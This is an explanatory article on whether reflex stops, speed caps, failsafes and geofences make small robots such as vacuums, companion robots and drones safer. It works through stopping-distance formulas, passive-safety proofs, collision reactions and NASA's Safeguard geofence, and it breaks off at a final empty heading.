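# Whether reflex stops and hard-coded limits make drones, companion robots and other small robots safer

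## What are reflex stops and fixed limits, and why do small robots rely on them?

Small robots such as camera drones, robot vacuums and companion robots commonly have two simple safeguards. A reflex stop is a rule that halts, lands or powers down the machine as soon as a sensed value crosses a threshold. It runs outside the planner, the software that decides where the robot goes and what it does next. A fixed limit is a boundary, such as a top speed, a force cap, a height ceiling or a forbidden area, that a maker or owner sets before operation and the planner cannot change. Neither safeguard requires a model of the robot's surroundings. A cliff sensor detects whether there is floor beneath it, and a speed cap compares the robot's speed with a set maximum.

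Robot vacuums are the most familiar example. iRobot Education sells a programmable relative of the Roomba, the Create 3, which has four sensors on its underside to keep it on solid ground, according to the company's *iRobot® Create® 3 Hardware Overview*. When one of them detects a drop, which roboticists call a cliff, the robot drives away from the edge, whatever command it was carrying out. iRobot Education's *Reflexes* describes this as one of a family of high-priority behaviours that briefly override the user. The company also uses "reflex" for behaviours that aren't stops, such as the "stuck" and "panic" reflexes, which make a trapped robot try more aggressive manoeuvres.

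The same robot also has fixed limits. Its motors can drive it at 0.460 metres per second, but the default software limits it to 0.306 because, according to iRobot Education's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides*, a faster robot may not be able to stop in time after it detects a cliff. All the cliff sensors are at the front, so the robot cannot detect stairs behind it. It may therefore reverse only briefly, and only after driving forward. If someone picks it up and puts it down elsewhere, the reversing limit applies at once.

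Pepper, a wheeled humanoid that Aldebaran built as a companion and receptionist, stops farther from obstacles when it is moving faster. *External-collision avoidance*, part of the documentation for Pepper's operating system, NAOqi, gives a default speed of 0.35 metres per second and a maximum of 0.55. The robot stops when an obstacle ahead comes within a "security distance", which grows from 0.12 metres at the slowest speed to 0.30 at the default and 0.40 at the maximum. In the four blind zones between Pepper's sensors, the software slows the arms instead, on the reasoning that a slow arm may hit somebody but will not hurt them.

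A drone cannot just switch off in midair. PX4, an open-source autopilot, gives each kind of fault a pre-set response, which drone makers call a failsafe. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes what happens when the remote control drops out. The drone keeps flying on the last known stick position until a timeout expires, so the timeout has to be short. COEX's *Failsafe configuration*, a guide for an educational drone kit, recommends half a second. When the timeout expires, a PX4 drone by default holds its position for a few seconds, which gives the pilot time to notice or reconnect. It then returns to its launch point, lands, or does whatever else the owner chose. A geofence, which keeps a drone inside or outside a mapped area, combines a fixed limit, the boundary, with a failsafe that starts when the drone crosses it.

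Every reflex stop has the same five parts.

| Part | Robot vacuum at a stair | Companion robot near a person | Drone without its remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Infrared cliff sensors | Lasers, sonar and a 3D sensor | Radio receiver |
| Threshold | A minimum reflection from the floor | 0.30 m ahead, at 0.35 m/s | 0.5 s since the last command |
| Trigger | Floor missing under the front edge | Obstacle inside the security distance | No command within the timeout |
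| Response | Drive away from the edge | End the movement | Hold position, then land |
| Safe state | On level floor, clear of the drop | Standing still | On the ground, motors off |

The safe state, the condition a stop is supposed to leave the robot in, differs most from machine to machine. A vacuum on a carpet stays safe without power or control, but a hovering drone needs both, and its battery is running down. The PX4 autopilot therefore ranks its responses by severity, from a warning through holding, returning, landing and stopping the motors to flight termination, which shuts off all controllers and may open a parachute. If two faults coincide, it takes the more severe response.

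A reflex stop can fail by firing when there is no hazard (a false trigger) or by not firing when there is one (a missed trigger). Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. A button that a person presses, like the one in Aldebaran's *PEPPER* instructions for emergencies such as spilled liquid, is not a reflex stop, because the person notices the hazard and decides whether to stop the robot.

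### Between the planner and the motors

Robot software usually comes in layers. A planner at the top works over seconds or minutes, and a motor controller at the bottom adjusts the wheels or propellers many times a second. Reflex stops and fixed limits belong between them, where every command has to pass, so that a limit can reduce a command or a stop can replace it.

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) describe a clear version of this design, though for naval underwater vehicles rather than small robots. The top level selects the next mission goal by pure logic, without using the vehicle's speed or position. The middle level runs behaviours such as sonar obstacle avoidance and keeps a model of the surroundings. The bottom level, which they call "typically reactive in nature", controls the rudders and engines in real time.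 They compare the levels to a submarine's captain, watch officers and crew.

A household robot can have a separate processor for its motors and sensors. In *VacuumRobot*, the hobbyist codetiger describes taking apart a 3irobotix CRL-200S vacuum and finding a microcontroller for these parts, alongside a quad-core chip that probably handles high-level logic and Wi-Fi. A stop that runs on the microcontroller could keep working if the main computer crashed. Pepper's obstacle stop lacks that independence because it works only while two separate software modules are running, one that describes obstacles and one that moves the robot.

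Robots differ in how easily their fixed limits can be turned off. One software setting switches off all of the Create 3's limits, and it is on the same programming interface that outside programs use to control the robot, so a badly written planner could presumably change it. On Pepper, disabling the stop for the moving base requires the owner's consent, but disabling protection for the arms does not, as Maxtronics' *External-collision avoidance API* explains. Vector, a miniature companion robot from Anki, is stricter. *Mandatory physical reactions*, part of the community documentation by randym32 (2020), lists its responses to cliffs, falls and being picked up as reactions "that can't be skipped".

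### What "low-resource" means in figures

A low-resource robot is one whose safety functions must run on a small processor with little memory, few sensors and a small battery. Drones show these limits most clearly. The table compares the palm-sized drone in Bitcraze's *Crazyflie 2.1 Brushless* with the Pixhawk 6X, a flight controller for larger aircraft described in Holybro's *Technical Specification*, and the vacuum that codetiger dismantled.

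| Machine | Main processor | Working memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazyflie 2.1 Brushless | 168 MHz | 192 kB | 1 MB |
| Pixhawk 6X | 480 MHz | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| CRL-200S vacuum | Quad-core | 512 MB | 256 MB |

The vacuum's main computer has more than 2,500 times the working memory of the Crazyflie. Companion robots can also have capable computers. Vision Systems Design's *Anki’s new miniature Vector offers a new type of home robot* lists a 1.2 GHz processor for Vector. Vector's sensing is more limited. Its forward distance sensor covers a 25-degree cone and reaches at most 1.2 metres, and Anki puts the useful range closer to 0.3 metres. The Crazyflie can carry an add-on that measures distances up to 4 metres in five directions, but not downward, according to Bitcraze's *Multi-ranger deck*.

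Small robots also have little energy. The Crazyflie weighs 32 grams and flies for ten minutes after an hour of charging, so every gram of sensor shortens the flight. iRobot Education's *Create 3 educational robot* lists a battery of 1,800 milliamp-hours for the Create 3. At the robot's nominal 14.4 volts, that is about 26 watt-hours for both the wheels and the electronics.

Small chips can still run a reasoning program. In *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms*, Halakou, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) put a belief-desire-intention agent on a two-wheeled robot with 264 kB of working memory. This type of program stores facts about its surroundings, has a goal and selects a stored plan that fits both. The robot followed lines on the floor through a maze, turning left wherever it could, and reached the exit in 59 seconds and 287 reasoning cycles. Updating the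 stored facts took at most 0.022 milliseconds, and selecting a plan took at most 0.153 milliseconds. The program used 6.25% of the memory.

The same measurements show why a robot like this would still benefit from a separate reflex. Carrying out the selected plan took 197 milliseconds on average and 3.7 seconds at worst, because the robot followed a long stretch of line without returning to the reasoning step. A hazard rule stored only among the agent's plans could have been delayed for that whole time. At its capped speed, the Create 3 travels more than a metre in 3.7 seconds. Halakou and colleagues showed that the reasoning was fast enough, but they did not test how the robot responds to a hazard.

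Simple rules suit cheap hardware mainly because they fit within its limited processing power and memory. Comparing a distance with a threshold takes a handful of instructions, while recognising a child in a camera image takes far more computation and memory. Small hardware is becoming more capable, and Halakou and colleagues cite a robot of less than 22 grams that follows a target using its own camera and microcontroller. Certified safety hardware is harder to add. Clearpath Robotics, which makes larger ground vehicles, notes that engineers must design parts such as safety-rated laser scanners into the machine, which can take significant effort.

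A small robot could instead send its sensor data to a bigger computer, but Halakou and colleagues point out that this lengthens the delay between sensing and acting. It also fails whenever the network does. Vector needs an internet connection to process voice commands, as heise online's *Anki Vector* reports, but the robot's own software handles its cliff reaction. During an outage, it cannot answer questions but can still back away from the edge of a table.

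### Reflex agents and rule lists

Artificial intelligence textbooks call a program a "simple reflex agent" if it chooses each action from the current sensor reading alone, using "if this, then that" rules. *Establishing Reliable Robot Behavior using Capability Analysis Tables* (2020) includes a table of rules for a vacuum robot that comes close to this. If the bumper registers contact, one wheel turns forward and the other backward. If the cliff sensor fires, both wheels turn backward. If neither happens, both turn forward. The table also includes what the robot was doing a moment earlier, so the robot is not strictly a simple reflex agent, but its driving rules fit in three rows that anyone can read and check.

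In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built mobile robots from layers of such rules, each linking sensors to motors without a central model of the world. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, and higher layers added wandering and exploring. Higher layers could suppress lower ones, but safety designs generally reverse that priority. Teaching slides from VeRLab, a Brazilian robotics laboratory, show the usual arrangement, in which "touch" outranks "turn", "turn" outranks "wander", and only one process controls the motors at a time. More recently, *Safe Robot Reflexes* (Vorndamme, Melone et al., 2024) proposed a framework for selecting and adjusting a robot's reaction to a collision according to the context.

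Fixed limits came instead from attempts to write down what a robot must never do. Isaac Asimov's First Law, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn part of this law into something a planner could compute. Their main constraint, "dont-disturb", applies to a condition C, such as "this file exists or has a backup". If C holds before a plan begins, the plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if C still holds after every step. The agent must not create new violations, but it need not repair old ones. A weaker constraint, "restore", requires only that C hold again at the end, so the agent must clean up after itself. Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's orders, which take priority over restore.

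The planner checks each action it considers adding against the constraint. If the action threatens C, the planner has four options. It can establish that C was already false, so there is nothing to protect. It can prevent the harmful side effect, or make the effect harmless, for instance by backing up a file before deleting it. If none of these works, it must drop the action and look for another. The check takes little computation, since the work grows only with the number of effects and the length of the constraint.

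Weld and Etzioni considered using reactive rules to make agents safe but rejected the idea because engineers would have to rework the rules for every goal the agent might pursue and every user with a different notion of harm. This is a good objection to relying on reflexes alone for safety, but it applies much less to a cliff sensor, because falling downstairs is bad under nearly any goal and for nearly any owner. Weld and Etzioni's own method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information and that nothing else changes the world. Neither assumption holds in a living room with a toddler. They listed weakening these assumptions as the most important open problem.

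Brutzman and colleagues dealt with the difficulty by requiring every constraint to be a yes-or-no question that a sensor, a simulation or a human supervisor can answer, such as whether the vehicle is outside a hazardous area. A violation counts as a failed task, and the mission moves to its next branch. Speed caps and geofences meet this requirement easily, but "Do not injure anyone" meets it only if somebody first translates it into quantities that the robot can measure.

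### What "safer" means

Whether these devices make a robot safer is a question about expected harm. For each kind of accident *i*, let *pᵢ* be its probability over a given amount of use and *sᵢ* its severity. The expected harm is the sum

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

and a safeguard makes the robot safer if H is lower with it than with a stated alternative. The sum has to include accidents that the safeguard causes, and the job has to stay the same, since a drone that never takes off hurts almost nobody. Severity is the hard part to measure. No natural scale says how many bruises equal a fracture, so a comparison can turn on the weights that somebody chose.

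Whether a fixed rule is a good choice depends on the alternatives as well as on how much harm it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 10,000 flights, drones with no lost-link rule cause one serious injury, with a severity of 10. Drones that land on the spot when they lose their control link avoid that injury but come down on two people, with a severity of 3 each. The rule cuts expected harm from 10 to 6, but if a more elaborate safeguard would cut it to 2, the rule is the worse choice.

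Small robots have three alternatives to reflex stops and fixed limits. The first is no automatic safeguard, an option some manufacturers choose. Pollen Robotics' *Safety guidelines* warn that its humanoid Reachy 2 will not stop for obstacles, including people, and tell users to keep a metre clear on every side. The Crazyflie's distance sensors supply data, but the robot does not react to obstacles by default. The second alternative is a verified safeguard, such as a backup controller whose designers have proved that it keeps the robot within its limits. The third is a learned safeguard, which a robot acquires through training. A plain stop can easily work better than no safeguard but worse than a verified or learned one.

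## When does a stop come in time to prevent harm?

To avoid a collision by stopping, a robot has to come to rest before it reaches the obstacle. The distance it needs has two parts. The first comes from the delay *t*, in which the sensor takes a reading, the software compares it with the threshold and the brakes begin to act. The robot is still travelling at its full speed *v*, so it covers *v·t*. It then slows down with deceleration *a*, which takes *v/a* seconds. Its speed falls steadily from *v* to zero, so it averages *v*/2 over that time and covers *v*²/(2*a*). The stopping distance is the sum:

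d = v·t + v²/(2a)

If a companion robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, starts braking after a delay of 0.1 seconds and decelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it travels 0.05 metres before braking and 0.125 metres while braking, or about 0.18 metres in all. Even Vector's short-range forward sensor reaches that far.

A drone is harder to stop in time. At 5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it travels 1 metre before it brakes and 3.1 metres while braking. The total of about 4.1 metres is slightly more than the 4-metre range of a distance sensor like the Crazyflie's. Setting *d* to 4 and solving for *v* gives a maximum speed of about 4.9 metres per second, so the drone's reflex stop works only with a fixed speed limit.

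Small differences in speed matter because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The Create 3's default speed cap, about two-thirds of what its motors can reach, cuts its braking distance by more than half. A long delay before a stop begins can be as dangerous as a high speed. A drone flying at 5 metres per second travels 2.5 metres before its failsafe begins if it waits half a second to treat its remote control as lost.

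The next table shows how the drone's highest safe speed changes when a designer improves one value at a time. The obstacle is stationary throughout.

| Drone | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 4 m range, 0.2 s delay, 4 m/s² braking | 4.9 m/s |
| Delay halved to 0.1 s | 5.3 m/s |
| Braking doubled to 8 m/s² | 6.6 m/s |
| Range doubled to 8 m | 7.2 m/s |

### Dodging instead of braking

A drone can also move aside. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, fitted a small drone with a radar and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and had it dodge balls. They use a formula from earlier research for the highest speed at which a drone can still dodge a stationary obstacle:

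v = R / (t + 2√(r/a))

*R* is the sensing range, *r* is how far the drone must move sideways and *a* is its sideways acceleration. The square-root term is the time the drone takes to speed up sideways and slow down again. With a range of 2 metres, a sideways move of 0.8 metres and an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, cutting the delay from 26 milliseconds to 7 raises the permitted speed only from 3.38 to 3.49 metres per second. Doubling the range doubles the permitted speed.

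Their flight measurements support this. Processing a radar frame took about 14 milliseconds and deciding to dodge took a median of 61 milliseconds, but the dodge took 330. The drone avoided the ball in all 20 tethered indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres, flying at up to 5 metres per second. It started to react 1.5 seconds before a predicted collision, although it needed only about 0.4 seconds. At 5 metres per second, a drone travels 7.5 metres in 1.5 seconds, so one with a sensor range of 4 metres could not trigger that early.

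With a short-range sensor, stopping may be the better choice. If the drone in the table above has a sensor range of 4 metres, it can fly at up to 4.9 metres per second and still stop in time, but only 3.7 if it is to dodge by moving 0.8 metres sideways. With a range of 8 metres, the limits are nearly equal, at 7.2 for a stop and 7.3 for a dodge. The maximum speed grows in proportion to range for a dodge, but closer to the square root of range for a stop.

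Delay matters more when the software needs several camera images to be sure of an obstacle, because each image adds its processing time. *EdgeFlowNet* (2024), which describes vision software for tiny robots that runs on about one watt, includes this effect in its estimate of a drone's theoretical safe speed. Faster processing raised the estimate by about 77%, even though the faster software was less accurate. A quadrotor also has to tilt before it can accelerate in a new direction. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds the time this rotation takes to the delay. Simpler formulas leave out the rotation time because they treat the drone as a point.

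These speeds all assume a stationary obstacle. If the obstacle is approaching, Mandaokar and Rinner subtract its speed from the drone's maximum safe speed. A drone that can safely fly at 5 metres per second towards a wall can safely fly at only 2 metres per second towards a cyclist approaching at 3.

### Reaching the safe state and remaining in it

A stop is useful only if it triggers while the robot can still reach its safe state, and if the robot can then stay there without harm. Having enough distance to stop is one case of this condition.

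The first half of the condition fails when a robot enters what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, a combination of position and speed from which it will crash whatever it does. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) defines a "braking" version, from which the robot will hit something before it comes to rest, however it brakes. If the drone flying at 5 metres per second can brake only in a straight line, it enters this braking state 3.1 metres from a wall. Because of its delay, the trigger has to fire at least a metre before that point.

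Stopping safely is harder for a drone than for a vacuum, because a drone that loses power in the air falls. Standing still is usually safe for a ground robot, but it depends on where the robot stops. *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a robot that drives onto a railway track because it would have time to stop before a train hit it. The robot stops in time, but the train cannot brake fast enough and runs it over.

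Maček and colleagues used this example to separate two guarantees. Under passive safety, the robot is standing still if a collision happens. A state is passively safe if the robot has at least one braking manoeuvre that stays collision-free until it has stopped. Under "passive friendly" safety, the other party must also have had time to stop, so the manoeuvre must stay collision-free for the robot's braking time plus the longest braking time of anything else moving nearby. The robot on the railway track satisfies the first definition but not the second.

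Passive safety allows some collisions, but Bouraine and colleagues argue that a robot with limited sensors cannot guarantee much more. If the robot doesn't know what a moving object will do, it has to allow for every place the object could reach, which is a disc that grows at the object's top speed. It has to do the same for every hidden spot from which somebody might emerge. Given enough time, the discs cover the whole room, and no path is certain to stay free of collisions forever. The robot can still make sure that it stops before the discs reach it. If everything that moved were passively safe, nothing would ever collide, but toddlers and dogs don't reliably stop in time and may run into a stopped robot.

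### Proofs for ground robots

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved both guarantees for wheeled robots that drive forwards along curves. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their robot may always brake, but it may speed up or choose a new curve only if the nearest obstacle is far enough away. The proofs establish what "far enough" has to mean. For stationary obstacles, the distance *D* must satisfy

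D > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where *b* is the weakest braking the robot can count on, *A* is its strongest acceleration and ε is the longest time before it can react again. The first term is the braking distance. The second covers a robot that accelerates at full power for the whole of ε and then has to brake away the extra speed. If *A* is zero, the right-hand side shrinks to εv + v²/(2b), the stopping distance derived above.

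For passive safety near moving obstacles, the robot must also allow for how far an obstacle with top speed *V* can move towards it while the robot reacts and stops. This adds V(ε + (v + Aε)/b) to the distance the robot must keep. Passive friendly safety also adds the obstacle's own stopping distance, τV + V²/(2bₒ), where τ is the obstacle's reaction time and bₒ is its braking.

These terms grow quickly for the companion robot in the first example. Suppose it moves at a steady 0.5 metres per second while a person walks towards it at 1 metre per second. The person takes half a second to react, then slows down at 2 metres per second squared.

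| Guarantee | What the distance has to cover | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| No collision with stationary obstacles | The robot's reaction and braking | 0.18 m |
| Passive safety | Also the person's approach in that time | 0.78 m |
| Passive friendly safety | Also the person's own reaction and braking | 1.53 m |

A distance threshold that is ample for furniture can be far too short for people. Mitsch and colleagues also used their bounds to calculate how fast a robot may drive. With braking and acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a reaction time of 0.05 seconds and 1.25 metres of clearance, a robot may drive at 1.48 metres per second if nothing else moves, but at only 0.77 if obstacles may move at 1 metre per second. In a doorway with 0.25 metres of clearance, allowing for obstacles that move at 1 metre per second cuts the robot's speed from 0.61 to 0.12 metres per second. A robot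 with stronger braking and acceleration but a reaction time of 0.1 seconds could not pass through the doorway if obstacles might move at 2 metres per second.

A robot that never moves would satisfy all these safety guarantees. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved that a robot with suitable controls can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection, provided nobody blocks its way forever.

The proofs hold for a real robot only if it fits the model. It must know the position of the nearest obstacle, a top speed that no obstacle exceeds, the least braking it can rely on and its longest reaction time. Mitsch and colleagues showed that the obstacle's position and the braking need not be known exactly, as long as the errors have known bounds. If the robot's estimate of its own position may be 5 centimetres out, it must keep 5 centimetres more distance. If a slippery floor may halve its braking,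 it must allow twice the braking distance. If its speed reading may be wrong, it must assume the highest speed consistent with the reading. The guarantee no longer holds if an error exceeds these bounds, such as when the sensor misses a glass door entirely.

Many cheap robots fail the first requirement because they have sensors only at the front. For these, Mitsch and colleagues proved a narrower property, "passive orientation safety", which covers only obstacles in the robot's field of view. The robot must always be able to stop before it leaves the area it could observe when it chose its path. A collision doesn't violate the property if an obstacle runs into the robot from behind. The Create 3's limit on reversing follows similar reasoning.

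### Does the assumption about people hold?

*Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments* (Liu, Roehm and colleagues, 2017) compares a model of how people walk with video of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich. In the model, people walk at up to 2 metres per second and change their velocity only gradually. Of 20,084 predictions of where a pedestrian could be over the next 1.6 seconds, 98.8% were correct. In 229 of the 241 failures, the pedestrian was moving faster than 2 metres per second. In the other 12, the pedestrian changed direction too abruptly for the model.

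Most of these people would have been nowhere near a robot's path, so a failed prediction usually would not have led to a collision. But people switch from walking to running at roughly 2 metres per second, so the guarantee is weakest around people who run. Liu and colleagues suggest using their model where rules can keep people to a walk, as in a factory. Such a rule would be hard to enforce on a young child at home. A designer could instead raise the assumed top speed, but then the robot would have to stop more often.

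Frequent stopping is already a problem at 2 metres per second. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second moving through a crowd of 25 or 60 pedestrians. One version used a fixed safety zone of the kind that ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, allows. It assumed that anybody might walk towards the robot at full speed at any moment, and the robot averaged 0.64 metres per second in an easy situation and 0.27 in a difficult one. A second version predicted where each person could go from their current speed and direction, and it averaged 1 metre per second in the easy situation and 0.92 in the difficult one.

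That improvement would be hard to achieve on a low-resource robot. The simulation supplied every pedestrian's position and velocity with only a small uncertainty, whereas a real robot would have to track people with its own sensors. The predictions also came from a 14-megabyte table, and the Crazyflie has 1 megabyte of storage. A robot vacuum's main computer could hold the table, but the robot would still need to track people. Cheap robots are more likely to need either a large stopping zone that makes them slow or a small one that relies on people keeping out of the way.

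### Stops that act after contact

A stop triggered by contact cannot prevent the collision. A bumper switch closes when the robot touches something, and the robot then still needs its full stopping distance. At 0.5 metres per second, the companion robot would travel up to 0.18 metres after contact. Whether that hurts someone depends on the force. Most research on this concerns robot arms rather than small robots, though the basic physics is the same.

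Vorndamme and colleagues divide an impact into two phases. In the first, the robot and the body part strike each other so quickly that no controller can reduce the force. The peak depends mainly on the robot's speed and on its effective mass at the point of contact. A simple model treats the contact as a spring with stiffness *k*. If all the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring, then ½mv² = F²/(2k), so the peak force is

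F = v√(mk)

where *m* is the effective mass of the two colliding bodies and *v* is their relative speed. Halving the speed halves the force. Mass has a weaker effect, so an 800-gram drone would hit with about five times the force of the 32-gram Crazyflie at the same speed, although it weighs 25 times as much. Soft padding lowers *k*. Pressure is the force divided by the area of contact, which is why a sharp corner can injure at a force that a flat panel would spread harmlessly.

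ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people, sets thresholds for force and pressure based on research into when people begin to feel pain. The force thresholds vary with the part of the body. A collision counts as safe if the brief force of the impact and the sustained force afterwards both stay below their thresholds. No reaction is fast enough to lower the initial peak in force, so in practice a designer can meet the impact threshold only by setting a fixed limit on the robot's speed before contact.

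A reflex can help in the second phase, when the robot may keep pushing someone or trap them against a wall. According to Vorndamme and colleagues, this phase causes most real injuries, and especially deaths, which is why a rapid stop became the only standardised reaction to a collision. A stop ends the pushing, but an arm that holds its position can keep a hand trapped against a table. They recommend a "zero-g" reaction in that case, in which the motors support only the arm's own weight so that the person can push the arm away. If nothing confines the person, they prefer a stop, because the robot stays on its path and can easily resume its work.

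In collision tests at the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2022), contact generally ended within 250 milliseconds unless the robot's reaction included a stop. But the farther a robot moves away, the more likely it is to hit something else. TUM teaching slides list other options, such as retreating quickly in the direction of the contact force, or slowing down and reversing along the planned path.

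Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues had already tested such collision reactions on a lightweight arm (*Collision detection and reaction*, 2008) and found that they could contribute significantly to safety. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer later surveyed methods for detecting a collision anywhere on a robot's body and identifying its characteristics (*Robot Collisions*, 2017). Yet in 2024, Vorndamme and colleagues still described advanced reflexes as confined to laboratories.

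Vorndamme and colleagues attribute this largely to certification. The maker of a robot that could hurt somebody has to show that it is safe in every mode of operation, for the particular task and setting. This is easier if the robot stops, because the maker does not have to consider where it moves afterwards. If the robot retreats or floats, that movement needs a separate assessment, and they found no complete method for designing and choosing reflexes that complied with the relevant standards. The standards also treat unforeseen events as invalid operation, so a manufacturer that designs for such events may expose itself to legal claims. Reflexes that rely on machine learning are harder still to certify because they lack the safety guarantees that the standards require.

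Another reason is that, to choose between stopping and floating, the robot has to detect whether the person is trapped. It may also need to detect whether it is holding a knife or a cup of hot coffee, and what is behind it. Vorndamme and colleagues built a framework that sorts collisions by these features and matches them with tested reflexes, ten of which they designed themselves. But it assumes one robot, one person and one unexpected contact at a time, and they concede that some situations call for perception beyond the state of the art. A reflex that needs this much information loses the main advantage of a simple threshold on cheap hardware.

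Robot vacuums avoid most of this difficulty because they turn away after a bump, whatever they have touched. This rule is probably acceptable because a vacuum is slow and close to the floor, so a second bump does little harm. A fast drone or a heavy humanoid could not rely on the same rule.

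## How does a geofence that cuts the motors work?

A geofence that orders a drone to turn back is useless if the autopilot has failed. The surest way to keep the drone inside its boundary is then to end the flight. NASA's Langley Research Center built a separate device for this, called Safeguard, with its own sensors and processor. It compares the drone's position with boundaries loaded before take-off and can trigger a cutter that severs the power supply to the motors.

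The design rests on two claims from *SAFEGUARD* (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, 2016). First, losing a drone is not in itself a catastrophe, because nobody is on board. Second, if a drone stays over places where a crash would hurt nobody, its other equipment need not meet the standards for crewed aircraft. A crash on empty ground is therefore the safe state. Cutting the motors protects people outside the fence, but not anyone directly below the drone.

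Engineers call this a simplex architecture. A part simple enough to check thoroughly limits a part that is too complex to check that way, in this case the autopilot.

### Loading the boundaries and finding the position

Before the flight, the operator enters the corners of a polygon, with a minimum and maximum altitude. The operator can set only one "stay-in" region, but any number of "stay-out" regions inside it, such as buildings. The operator also enters figures that describe how the drone moves and falls. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, explains that the team handled the boundary data under standards for airliners' navigation databases, which require evidence that the data are accurate, current and uncorrupted.

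Safeguard has two main outputs, one for warnings and one for termination. It sets both to "violation" at start-up and changes them to "compliant" only when it has enough evidence that the drone is within all its limits. This prevents the drone from taking off before the fence is working. In flight, Safeguard updates both outputs with every new position reading.

The position comes from a satellite receiver, an altimeter and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Buildings can block or reflect satellite signals, so the design allows for a second position source that doesn't depend on satellites. The team tested Locata, a network of ground transmitters, as this second source, but it works only within range of the transmitters.

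*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that compared two GPS sources and terminated the flight if either source failed or if their readings differed too much. The system could therefore cut a drone's motors in the middle of its permitted area because a receiver had stopped working.

### Inside or outside?

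Safeguard uses two methods to determine whether a point is inside a polygon. The first, ray casting, draws a line outwards from the drone in one direction and counts how many edges it crosses. The drone is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

The second method computes a winding number, which is the number of times the boundary goes around the drone. *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, by Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, describes a version that needs no angles. This version puts the drone at the centre of a coordinate system and notes which of the four quadrants each corner of the polygon falls in. It then follows the edges in order, adding 1 for each edge that moves one quadrant anticlockwise and subtracting 1 for each that moves one quadrant clockwise. An edge that stays in its quadrant adds nothing. If an edge joins opposite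 quadrants, a further calculation determines whether to add or subtract 2. A total of zero means the drone is outside.

Take a square field with corners at (0, 0), (50, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 50), in metres, and cast the ray north.

| Drone's position | Edges crossed | Quadrants of the corners, in order | Winding total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20) | 1 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Inside |
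| (20, −10) | 2 | 2, 1, 1, 2 | −1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 0 | Outside |

Both methods work for irregular shapes and take a few steps of arithmetic per edge, so a small processor can run them many times a second. A circular fence takes even less computation, because the software only compares the drone's distance from the centre with the radius. But a circle fits most sites badly, as *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) points out.

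### Where the motors have to stop

A drone without power keeps moving forward as it falls, so Safeguard has to cut the motors before the drone reaches the boundary it must never cross. The operator enters this boundary, called the hard boundary, and Safeguard adds two more inside it. The terminate boundary lies at a distance ε from the hard boundary, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel after the motors are cut. The warning boundary lies at a distance ρε from the hard boundary, where ρ is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses.

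At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can turn the drone around. If the drone still reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard treats it as out of control.

The largest part of ε is usually the fall itself. Without drag or wind, a drone in level flight at height *h* takes √(2h/g) seconds to reach the ground, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Its forward speed *v* stays the same during that time, so it travels

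x = v√(2h/g)

If the power fails at a height of 30 metres and a speed of 5 metres per second, the drone falls for 2.5 seconds and lands about 12.4 metres further on. The next table gives this distance for other speeds and heights.

| Speed | Cut at 15 m | Cut at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3.5 m | 4.9 m |
| 5 m/s | 8.7 m | 12.4 m |
| 8 m/s | 14.0 m | 19.8 m |

The drone in the earlier stopping example, also flying at 5 metres per second, needed 4.1 metres to brake. At any speed up to about 18 metres per second, a working drone with the same braking and reaction time stops in less distance than a powerless one travels horizontally while falling from 30 metres. A fence that cuts the motors therefore takes up more of the permitted area as a safety margin than one that brakes the drone.

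The factor ρ determines how long the autopilot has to respond. If ε covered only the fall, a drone at constant speed would take (ρ − 1)√(2h/g) seconds to get from the warning boundary to the terminate boundary. At 30 metres, that is half a second if ρ is 1.2 and 1.2 seconds if ρ is 1.5. This time doesn't depend on the drone's speed, but it is shorter at lower heights. Once the drone starts to brake, ε shrinks and the terminate boundary moves away from it. With braking of 4 metres per second squared, the boundary moves away at about 10 metres per second, faster than the drone approaches.

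Geuther and colleagues report that Safeguard's ε also allows for the drone accelerating towards the boundary for 0.55 seconds before it falls. Safeguard then adds the estimated error in position, a small allowance for the shape of the polygon and a "landing buffer" that the operator sets by hand. The landing buffer turned out to be the best place to allow for wind.

### What happened in flight

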